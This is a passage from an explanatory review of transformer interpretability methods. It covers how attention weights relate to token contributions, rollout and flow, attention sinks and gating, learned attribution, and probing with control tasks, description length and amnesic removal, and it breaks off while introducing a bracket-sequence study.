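Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention mostly describes what a model does rather than controlling it. In another experiment, they inserted commas at clause boundaries, which moved the right word up the larger Llama's ranking by about 3,300 places at a distance of 50 tokens. Inserting random words moved it up by only 280. They infer that tokens like these commas matter because of what their hidden states compute, not how much attention they get. But they inserted the random words at random places, so some of the difference may come from position.

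The evidence for their conclusion is suggestive but weak. They ran the Llama experiments with only two random seeds and confirmed the shift in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens. They also report the effects as changes in "degradation", but the only formula they give for it is a ratio of attention weights, so it is unclear how directly these figures measure the models' predictions.

A separate test did measure predictions. The models read four facts about people with invented names, then had to rank the right name above the other three, which would happen 25% of the time by chance.

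| Model | Attention lost between 5 and 80 tokens | Right name ranked first at 80 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 89.7% | 58.5% |
| OPT-1.3B | 81.7% | 84.0% |

Between Llama and OPT, the model that lost more attention did worse at retrieval, as one would expect if the decline in attention mattered. Dangal and Shakya nevertheless take this gap as their best evidence that the decline doesn't determine retrieval. Three models that differ in many other ways can't settle the question. Their evidence is stronger within each model, since OPT's score rose from 36% at 10 tokens to 84% at 80 while its attention fell. Even there, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance.

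The largest limitation is that Dangal and Shakya averaged attention over all heads and gave every head the same push. An average could easily miss what the few retrieval heads do. The experiments that switched those heads off also don't show whether other weights would give the same answer, because switching off a head removes everything it contributes. A more direct test would change only a retrieval head's attention weights, not its value vectors, and check whether the model still copies the right passage.

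## Whether a large attention weight means a large contribution

The size of an attention weight may be a poor guide to how much a token contributed, even when changing the weight would change the output. The weight multiplies a vector whose length varies, and in deeper layers that vector mixes information from several tokens. The product may also count against the model's answer instead of for it. Researchers have proposed a fix for each problem.

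### The length of the vector

A weight of 0.6 on a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06, while a weight of 0.1 on a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.2. Ranking the two tokens by weight alone would put the smaller contribution first.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, therefore measure the length of the whole product:

‖α f(x)‖, where f(x) = (x W_V + b) W_O

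Here x is the hidden state at a token, α is its attention weight, W_V and W_O are the head's value and output matrices, and b is a learned constant. The vector f(x) is what the head would add if it gave this token all its attention. Every number in the formula comes from the model's parameters or an ordinary run, so this is still a direct reading.

In BERT, the length of f(x) typically varies by about 22% around a head's average, so for many words the weight alone is probably a fair approximation of its contribution. But on 992 Wikipedia passages, Kobayashi and colleagues found that the separator token contributed little despite its very large weights, because its vectors were so short. The rank correlation between weight and length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and periods, and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This is good evidence for Clark and colleagues' idea that attention to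 the separator is a "no-op".

Common words also tend to contribute less in BERT because their vectors are shorter. A word's frequency rank had a correlation of 0.75 with its vector length but only 0.06 with its attention weight, so a heat map of the weights would not show this effect.

Vector lengths also gave better word alignments than attention weights in a German-to-English translation model. At the best layer, the error rate on a standard measure was 25.0% for vector lengths and 29.8% for weights. Two dedicated alignment programs scored 28.4% and 21.0%. The choice of which English word to pair with the weights made a bigger difference. When the decoder has just read "a" and is about to produce "student", its early layers attend to the German word for "a", so pairing the weights with "student" creates an apparent mistake. Kobayashi and colleagues paired the weights with the word just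 read instead, which lowered the best error rate for weights alone from 47.7% to 29.8%.

However, a vector's length doesn't indicate its direction. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel out, and a long vector may have nothing to do with the answer. Gema and colleagues' score for retrieval heads takes direction into account, but an analyst must specify the correct answer.

### Attention rollout and attention flow

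Vector lengths don't solve the problem of mixing, because a long vector at "waste" may carry information that came mostly from other words. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, propose two ways to trace attention back through the layers to the input. Both start by averaging the heads in each layer and computing

A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I

where W is the table of averaged attention weights and I is the identity matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. The identity matrix represents the running total, which carries each position's own vector forward unchanged.

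Suppose a two-layer model reads "not", "funny" and an end marker, and predicts a label from the end marker's hidden state. The numbers are invented. Each cell lists the shares for "not", "funny" and the end marker, in that order.

| Receiving position | Layer 1, W | Layer 1, A | Layer 2, W | Layer 2, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| not | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| funny | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
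| end marker | 0, 0.2, 0.8 | 0, 0.1, 0.9 | 0, 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 |

The hidden state at "funny" takes in "not" in layer 1. But the end marker gives no attention to "not" in layer 2, so a heat map of that layer suggests that the model ignored the negation.

Attention rollout treats the numbers in A as proportions. It multiplies them along each path from the end marker down to an input token and adds up the paths, which amounts to multiplying the two matrices:

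- not: 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16
- funny: 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.30
- end marker: 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54

Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and computes the most that could flow between the end marker and each token. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so "not" gets 0.4, "funny" gets 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, and the end marker gets 0.6. Each score is a separate maximum, so the scores don't sum to 1. They also differ less than the rollout scores do.

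Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that read a sentence up to its verb and predicted whether the verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each token in turn, ranked the tokens by how much the prediction changed, and compared that ranking with the rankings from attention.

| Rank correlation with blanking out | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
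| Raw attention | 0.69 | −0.11 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Rollout and flow help in the deeper layers. But in this small model, raw attention in the first layer, where each position still holds a single token, did about as well as either method did in the last layer. On a larger model that classified movie reviews, all three methods agreed poorly with gradient scores. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow.

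Both methods leave out the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks, and assume that the running total always counts for half. Rollout also ignores the model's prediction. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that, for image classifiers, rollout estimates each patch's contribution regardless of which class scores highest.

Depth can also cause a problem for rollout, because multiplying many such matrices can make the rows of the product alike. Every position then seems to draw on the input in nearly the same proportions. In *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*, Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) give a bound on how alike the rows must be, and find that the rows grow more alike with depth in transformers that predict a person's age from metabolic measurements. They use rollout to study how attention spreads through a model, and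 say that it is not a faithful attribution.

Rollout and flow are even less suited to text-generating models. Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favor early tokens in such models, because every later position can attend to them. *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model and tested whether it could find the relevant part of a passage. Rollout's average precision was 23.1%, compared with 73.7% for the paper's own method, which changes the attention to parts of the input and measures the effect. *AtMan* also describes attention flow as requiring too much computation for large language models.

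### Attention flow and Shapley values

Attention flow also has a theoretical defense, based on the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds on joining a game, taken over every order in which the players could join. For "dull" in "A dull and tedious film", the Shapley value is 0.27, the same as its LIME score. A player who never adds anything gets zero, and players who always add the same amount get equal credit.

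Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, proved that raw attention weights, rollout scores and leave-one-out scores can't be Shapley values except in degenerate cases. They argued that attention flow does give Shapley values if all the players are in one layer and the payoff is the total flow, so they recommended that researchers report attention flow alongside gradients.

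Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022), in *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, found a mistake in the proof. It assumes that blocking one token doesn't affect how much can flow through the others in its layer, but tokens can share limited capacity elsewhere in the network. In the example, "not" can carry 0.4 alone and "funny" can carry 0.5 alone, but together they can carry only 0.5 because both use the same pipe, which has a capacity of 0.4. "Not" therefore contributes 0.4 if it is added before "funny" and nothing if it is added after.

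Metzger and colleagues instead compute the flow for each token separately and define the payoff as the sum of those flows. This gives Shapley values, but "trivially", as they admit. Any list of scores would qualify if the payoff were defined as their sum. Even a correct version of the original proof would only have shown how to divide the flow of attention fairly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky themselves say that the total flow reflects the model's confidence, not whether its prediction is correct.

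### Weights without a sign

Softmax produces only positive numbers, so an attention weight can't show that a word counted against the model's answer. If a review praises "good service" but complains of "horrible garbage" and the model labels it negative, a heat map of the attention weights may highlight both phrases in the same color.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. Their test removes the word or image region with the largest score and checks whether the probability of the predicted label moves in the direction the score implies. A violation occurs if the score is positive but the model becomes more confident without that item. They averaged the results over three ways of removing items to reduce the influence of any one method's oddities.

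The usual correction is to multiply each attention weight by its gradient. If "good" has a weight of 0.4 and a gradient of −0.5 for the label "negative", its score is −0.2. Liu and colleagues also tried using only the gradient's sign or only its size.

| Violation rate | Restaurant and shop reviews | News topics | Questions about images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Weight × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |
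| Weight × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Weight × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |

Multiplying attention weights by the full gradient removes most of the violations. Multiplying them by only the gradient's size also cut the violation rate considerably, even though it can't produce a negative score. So part of the trouble with raw attention is that it ranks the wrong item first, which adding a minus sign alone would not fix. Weighting attention by vector length did about as badly as raw attention, presumably because lengths are always positive too.

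Violation rates rose for almost every method as Liu and colleagues added layers, and attention times gradient did worse in transformers than in simpler networks. The test covers only the top-ranked item, so passing it doesn't show that the rest of the ranking is right. Attention times gradient is also less direct than reading weights or vector lengths, because it requires a backward pass for a chosen label.

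### Attention sinks

The mismatch between weight and contribution is most extreme in large language models, where the first token often gets a large share of the attention whatever it is. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, discovered this while trying to save memory in long conversations. A model normally stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens. When they kept them for only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, Llama-2-13B's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose to 5,158. It was 5.40 when they kept them for the first four tokens and the latest 1,020.

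The content of the first four tokens hardly mattered. When Xiao and colleagues replaced them with line breaks, perplexity was still only 5.60. They called these early positions attention sinks. They explained that the sinks absorb a head's excess attention, which has to go somewhere because the head's weights must sum to 1. The first token suits this role because every later position can attend to it.

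To test this account, Xiao and colleagues trained small models with a special token at the start of every training example. These models needed to keep only that one early token to predict well, whereas an ordinary model needed to keep two or more.

A sink usually adds little to the running total. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Its keys are also short, but its attention weights are still large because the keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries. Kobayashi and colleagues found a similar pattern for BERT's separator, so measuring vector lengths should correct for most of the mismatch between weight and contribution.

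Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that sinks are useful because they keep a model from mixing information too much. A head that attends mainly to a vector close to zero leaves the other hidden states almost unchanged.

Later papers address why the sink forms at the first token. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink*, trace it to averaging. Most positions receive an average of several value vectors, but the first can attend only to itself, so its numbers vary more. Certain neurons in the feed-forward blocks then amplify the difference. Li and colleagues created sinks at other positions by changing which tokens a position could attend to, or by increasing the variance there. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) also points to the first token's unmixed value vector. This explanation is compatible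 with Barbero and colleagues' account, which concerns the sink's use rather than its location.

Deleting the first token from a heat map and rescaling the rest is risky. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis which found that sinks encode global information that affects the output. Sinks also don't always stay at the start. According to *One Token Is Enough* (2026), in diffusion language models they move around and often land on mask tokens or spaces.

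Sinks can badly distort summaries of attention. When Dangal and Shakya measured how attention falls with distance, the smaller Llama model seemed to give almost four times as much attention to a token 100 positions back as to one 5 positions back. They excluded the measurement at 100 positions because that token was the first in the text. The distortion would be even greater in rollout. If every position gave half its attention to the first token in each of 24 layers, rollout would attribute 99.9% of the result to that token, whatever the other weights were.

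### Gated attention

If sinks exist because a head can't switch itself off, giving it a switch should remove them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added one:

Y′ = Y × σ(X W)

Here Y is a head's output at one position, X is the hidden state there, W is a learned matrix, and σ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1. When the gate is near 0, the head adds almost nothing, whatever its attention weights are. Qiu and colleagues trained versions of a 15-billion-parameter model with different gates and measured the average share of attention on the first token.

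| Gate | Attention on the first token |
|---|---|
| None | 46.7% |
| Separate for each head, one value per entry of the output | 4.8% |
| Separate for each head, one value for the whole output | 7.3% |
| Shared by all heads | 30.1% |
| Applied to the value vectors before averaging | 29.7% |
| Same for every input | 36.4% |
| Unable to go below 0.5 | 45.1% |

These results strongly support the idea that sinks absorb unneeded attention. The sink almost disappeared when each head could close its own gate in response to the current token, but it stayed almost unchanged when no gate could close more than halfway. The best gate also improved the model's predictions, lowering perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76.

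The results fit less well with explanations that attribute attention sinks to extremely large activations in the first token's hidden state. Gating the value vectors cut the largest activations from about 1,053 to 125, yet the first token still received 29.7% of the attention. Qiu and colleagues conclude that such large activations are not necessary for a sink.

In 2026, researchers looked for simpler alternatives to gates. *One Token Is Enough* gives diffusion models one fixed sink token instead, on the grounds that gates add parameters and complexity. The added parameters can be few, though. Qiu and colleagues needed only 1.6 million when they used one gate value per head. Li and colleagues propose rescaling each head's output during training.

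Attention weights are more meaningful in a gated model, but an analyst also has to read the gate. In the version with the smallest sink, the average gate value was 0.116, so the gate removes most of the heads' output. If two heads have equally long vectors, a weight of 0.8 with a gate of 0.05 contributes 0.04, less than the 0.09 from a weight of 0.1 with a gate of 0.9. A single gate value per head doesn't change the ranking of tokens within that head, but it can reverse comparisons between heads.

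### Repairs made during training

Qiu and colleagues wanted a better language model, but other researchers have changed training specifically to make attention more faithful. Mohankumar and colleagues penalized similarity between hidden states, and Tutek and Šnajder tied each hidden state to its own word. Both methods made recurrent classifiers more sensitive to their attention weights. They address mixing in the hidden states themselves, whereas training on words that people marked targets only the weights.

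Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, added a third factor to the weighted average:

c = Σ hᵢ αᵢ sᵢ

The score sᵢ depends only on the word, not its context, so "waste" has the same score in every review. The experiments covered three ways of computing the score, on five datasets and five kinds of network, including BERT. Classification performance stayed about the same. The test of faithfulness was to delete the highest-ranked word and count how often the prediction changed.

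With the kind of attention that transformers use, the new factor made raw attention weights slightly less faithful as explanations but made attention times gradient more faithful. Deleting the word with the largest raw weight changed 5.4% of predictions without the factor and between 4.3% and 4.8% with it. When Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words by attention times gradient instead, the figure rose from 8.2% to between 11.3% and 12.6%. This is probably because the network can now encode a word's importance in sᵢ, which the gradient takes into account but the raw weight leaves out.

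Sparse attention replaces softmax with a function that can give exact zeros, so only a few positions get any weight. In 2021 Meister and colleagues found on three text classification tasks that this sparsity did not reliably point to a few influential words. The weights apply to hidden states, and the link between a hidden state and the word at its position was weak with or without sparsity. A position with zero weight contributes nothing directly at that step, but information from its word may still arrive through a neighboring position's hidden state. Meister and colleagues concluded that sparsity may even make attention less useful for understanding a model.

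### Learning which heads to trust

Most of these repairs correct the weights by a fixed formula. A newer approach leaves the model and its weights alone and learns from experiments how much each head's attention is worth. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, call their version AT2. It scores a piece of text s as

score(s) = Σ θₕ aₕ(s)

where aₕ(s) is the attention that head h gives to s while the model writes its answer, and θₕ is that head's learned coefficient.

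Suppose a model has two heads with coefficients of 3 and 0.1 (the numbers are invented). One sentence gets attention of 0.30 from the first head and 0.05 from the second, and another sentence gets 0.02 and 0.60. Averaging the heads would favor the second sentence, by 0.31 to 0.175, but AT2 scores the first sentence 0.905 and the second 0.12.

The training takes four steps:

1. Collect 2,000 prompts with the model's answers.
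2. For each one, make 32 altered versions, hiding each token of the source text with a probability of one half.
3. Record how probable the original answer is under each version.
4. Adjust the coefficients until the summed scores of the remaining text correlate as closely as possible with those probabilities.

This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but it only needs to be done once per model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, whereas a method like LIME runs the model dozens of times for every answer.

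Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on three language models by removing the five highest-scoring pieces of text and measuring how much less probable the answer became. They also checked whether the scores predicted the effects of random removals. AT2 consistently beat gradients and the plain average of all heads, and it did about as well as using many removals to fit a separate linear model to each answer. It worked even on Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model on which average attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

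On questions that required facts from two passages among many, Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard the less important passages, and the model's answers improved. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar method to image regions while a model is still reasoning. For a model with 32 layers of 36 heads, it uses 1,152 attention readings to predict the effect of removing each region.

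AT2 is only partly a direct reading, because its attention weights come from the run that produced the answer but its coefficients come from experiments on inputs and outputs. It is trained to predict the effect of removing text, which leave-one-out and LIME also measure, so agreement with those methods is a sign that the training worked, not independent evidence that attention explains the answer. Because the coefficients are the same for every text, AT2 will underweight the attention of a usually unimportant head when that head supplies the crucial fact. Lin and colleagues' finding that the active retrieval heads change from token to token suggests that this could happen fairly often.

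## Whether the model uses what a probe finds

Probing, like AT2, trains a small predictor on top of an unchanged model. But AT2 learns to predict something about the model's behavior, while a probe learns to predict a label that a person chose, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe scores well, the label can be worked out from the hidden state, but the model itself may never do this.

### How a probe works

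Building a probe takes five steps:

1. Freeze the model, so that training the probe can't change it.
2. Run the model on a large set of texts and save the hidden states from one layer.
3. Label each hidden state with the property of interest, such as the word's part of speech.
4. Train a small classifier to predict the label from the hidden state alone.
5. Test the classifier on hidden states that were not in its training data.

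The simplest classifier is linear:

p = softmax(W h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, and W and b are the probe's own parameters.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached linear probes to every layer of several image classifiers. In ResNet-50, which sorts photos into categories, the probes' error rate in predicting the category fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last, with an improvement at almost every step.

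A linear probe measures how accessible a property is, not how much information about it exists. A layer can therefore make a property easier for a probe to detect, even though it can't add information about the photo and can only keep or lose what the previous layer passed on. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with two versions of a picture of a lion, one of them printed as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information as the picture, but only the picture would warn someone about the lion in time.

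In the same study, the probes' error rate fell from 8% to 2% across the first layers of a small, untrained network for handwritten digits. A good probe score is therefore not enough to show that a model has learned something.

### Grammar trees in hidden states

The best-known positive result concerns grammar. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", the words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef, not the store, is out of food. Linguists represent this with a tree that links each word to the word it depends on. In this tree, "chef" is one link away from "was", and "store" is four.

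Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, tested whether distances between hidden states match distances in the tree. Their probe is a single matrix B, which defines a squared distance between words i and j:

d(i, j)² = ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

Training adjusts B to bring this squared distance as close as possible to the number of links between the two words, for all pairs of words in all the training sentences. Squared distance suits trees because it can match the number of links exactly. If each link is a step of length 1 at right angles to all the others, then by Pythagoras four links give a squared distance of 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4.

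Hewitt and Manning recovered a tree for each new sentence by connecting its words with the shortest set of links, then counted how many links matched the linguists' tree. ELMo, one of the models they tested, is a recurrent language model with two layers above its word vectors.

| Source of the tree | Correct links |
|---|---|
| ELMo's word vectors, without context | 26.8% |
| Linking each word to the next one | 48.9% |
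| An untrained recurrent layer on top of the word vectors | 59.8% |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0% |
| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5% |

This result is more convincing because the probe is quite restricted. The same matrix, B, has to work for every sentence, and the scores stopped improving once B kept 64 to 128 of the hidden states' 1,024 dimensions. The untrained layer shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training. *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, an essay that accompanies the paper, cautions that a probe can't determine whether a model has learned grammar, only whether the model encodes it in a way that this kind of probe can extract.

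### Did the probe learn the property itself?

A probe trains on labeled examples, so it could learn the task on its own and use the hidden states only to recognize words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how easily this happens. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45 part-of-speech tags, so "waste" might get tag 17 in every sentence. Because the assignments follow no linguistic pattern, a probe can do well on this control task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

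| Probe on ELMo, layer 1 | Part of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on parts of speech, but the largest is nearly as good at pure memorization. A probe of that size, trained to find the word that each word depends on, was slightly more accurate on the random version of the task (93.0%) than on the real one (92.3%). Dropout, then the most popular way to limit a probe's power, did not reliably help.

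Selectivity can also reverse a comparison between layers. A linear probe predicts parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer (97.2%) than from its second (96.6%), but its selectivity is higher on the second layer (31.4) than on the first (26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on recognizing the word, which is easier from that layer.

Researchers still use control tasks, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the hidden states encode the property. But random tags for words aren't always the right control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), copying some hidden states from a model's written reasoning into another run lets the model recover the answer, and probes predict which states will work. States from early in the reasoning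 work more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption behind control tasks that success on random tags can come only from the probe. Its own probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective in the study, though other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right, since a probe can't look up a word's tag unless the hidden state identifies the word. Low selectivity is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't show that the property is missing.

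### Counting the effort

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the hidden states and the labels, Bob has only the hidden states, and Alice wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. If a probe gives the right label a probability of p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits. With 45 equally likely tags, sending one takes about 5.5 bits. If the probe gives the right tag a probability of 0.9, sending it takes about 0.15 bits.

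Bob also needs the probe, so the full cost is

code length = cost of the probe + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where yᵢ is the label for hidden state hᵢ. One method counts the bits needed to describe the probe's parameters. Another avoids sending the probe. Alice sends a small batch of labels without any compression, both of them train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next batch. They retrain after every batch. If the property follows a simple pattern in the hidden states, the probe soon predicts well and the remaining labels are cheap.

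| ELMo hidden states | Accuracy, parts of speech | Accuracy, random tags | Code length, parts of speech | Code length, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors | 93.7% | 96.3% | 163 kilobits | 267 kilobits |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 85 kilobits | 470 kilobits |
| Layer 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 103 kilobits | 612 kilobits |

On layer 1, the two accuracies differ by less than 6 points, but the random tags need more than five times as many bits. On the plain word vectors, accuracy is higher for the random tags, while code length correctly favors the real ones. When Voita and Titov repeated that comparison with ten probe sizes, accuracy favored the random tags in eight cases and code length favored them in none.

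Code length also shows how much an untrained network contributes. On a larger dataset, encoding the parts of speech took 483 kilobits with word vectors, 273 with an untrained layer on top of them and 209 with ELMo's trained first layer. Mixing in neighboring words with random weights therefore accounts for about three-quarters of the trained layer's saving over word vectors.

### The case for more powerful probes

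Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the preference for simple probes. In their view, probing should estimate the mutual information between a property T and the hidden states R, which is how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before reading the hidden states, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains after an ideal reader has read them. A real probe is never better than ideal, so it needs an average of at least H(T | R) bits per label. If H(T) is 3 bits and a weak probe needs 1 bit per label, the hidden states hold at least 2 bits of information about the property. If a stronger probe needs only 0.5, they hold at least 2.5. The second bound is closer to the real amount, so a researcher should always use the best probe available.

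The mathematics is sound, but it implies that BERT's hidden states contain as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, and no more. BERT computes them from the sentence, so they can't add information, and different sentences almost certainly produce different hidden states, so none is lost. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and doubt that probing, so defined, makes sense as a scientific enterprise. They also estimated how much more information about grammar BERT provides than plain word vectors. For parts of speech, BERT's estimate was higher in only five of eleven languages. For grammatical relations, it was higher in every language tested, but by at most 12%.

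So mutual information is the wrong quantity for explaining a model, because a perfect probe would get the same result from the raw text. Ease of extraction matters more, and Pimentel and colleagues agree that it needs a formal definition. *Pareto Probing* (2020) proposes weighing a probe's accuracy and complexity together, since either is easy to game alone. But all such measures describe what is easy for a probe to extract. The model's next layer has its own fixed weights and may not use a property that any linear probe could extract.

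### Properties a model has no use for

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models on a task for which a property was useless, then probed the models for that property. The task, as in e-SNLI, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They kept only the training pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense. A model trained on these pairs can't use tense to tell the answers apart, because tense never varies. They did the same for singular subjects and singular objects, and trained comparison models on equally large samples of ordinary pairs.

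| Property | Probe accuracy, property varied in training | Probe accuracy, property never varied |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% |
| Number of the subject | 79.5% | 78.8% |
| Number of the object | 76.1% | 75.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. These figures are for a recurrent network that averages its hidden states, and the other networks gave similar results. The probes couldn't have memorized particular words, because the words that carried the property differed between training and testing.

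Much of the information came from the word vectors, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That was still above chance, and in artificial tasks the networks encoded properties that were random with respect to the answer. A researcher who had seen only the 82.8% might have concluded that the model reasons about tense, although the task did not require it.

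### Removing a property from the hidden states

A more direct way to find out whether a model uses a property is to change the hidden state and watch the output. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, remove the property and let the model continue without it. They train a linear probe, take the direction w that it relies on (scaled to length 1) and subtract whatever the hidden state contains along it:

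h′ = h − (w · h) w

If h is (3, 4, 2) and w is (1, 0, 0), the result is (0, 4, 2). The first entry is now 0 for every word, so a probe can't use it to tell words apart. Other directions may still encode the property, so the researchers train a new probe on what is left, remove its direction too, and repeat this until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label.

They applied this to BERT's last layer and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. Without any removal, it was right 94% of the time, a high figure because the word was visible in the input. Any damage to a hidden state could lower this figure, so they also removed an equal number of random directions for comparison.

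| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Right word after removal | Right word after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
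| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT clearly needs something in the part-of-speech directions, since removing them does far more harm than removing random ones. But it doesn't need the starts and ends of phrases at this point, although a probe finds them easily. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from removal. (Six is too few to establish much about a correlation, but the phrase results don't depend on it.)

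Those results support only a narrow conclusion because, as Elazar and colleagues point out, BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but not in the last one. When they hid the word from BERT, so that it had to predict the word from context, removing phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by 0.8 and 1.5 points, slightly more than random removal did. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can detect, so a later layer could still use the property if it remains in a more complicated form.

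### How much damage is due to the property?

The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret. BERT's hidden states have 768 entries, so removing 738 directions leaves almost nothing, whatever those directions encode. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeats three of the experiments with the original procedure and with two more precise ones. One of these, mean projection, removes only one direction per label, which points from the average hidden state for all the other labels to the average for that label. For grammatical relations, it removes 41 directions.

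| Property removed | Original method | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 kinds | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 kinds | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

With the original method, random removal did more harm than targeted removal for two of the three properties, so those drops are not evidence that BERT uses those properties. With mean projection, targeted removal always did more harm, and random removal did almost none. These results still support the conclusion that BERT uses the properties, but the effect is much smaller, with removal of grammatical relations causing a drop of about 15 points instead of 85. LEACE, a method that provably removes everything a linear probe could use, gave even smaller drops.

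Dobrzeniecka and colleagues then gave the correct labels back to the altered model and retrained its final step. With the more precise methods, accuracy returned to about 97%, which suggests that these methods had removed little else that the model needed.

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) combines the two requirements in one number. Completeness C is how thoroughly an edit changes the target property, and selectivity S, in a different sense from Hewitt and Liang's, is how well it preserves other properties. Reliability is their harmonic mean:

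R = 2CS / (C + S)

An edit that does nothing preserves everything, so its selectivity S is 1, but its completeness C is 0, which makes its score R 0 too. An edit with a C of 0.9 and an S of 0.5 has an R of 0.64.

### Readable but not used

Language is a difficult test case because nobody knows for certain which properties a language model needs. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, avoided this problem by training small transformers on sequences of nested brackets such as "( [ { } ] )". To produce the right closing bracket, a model only has to track the most recently opened bracket that is still open. It could also track depth, the number of open brackets, but doesn't strictly need to.

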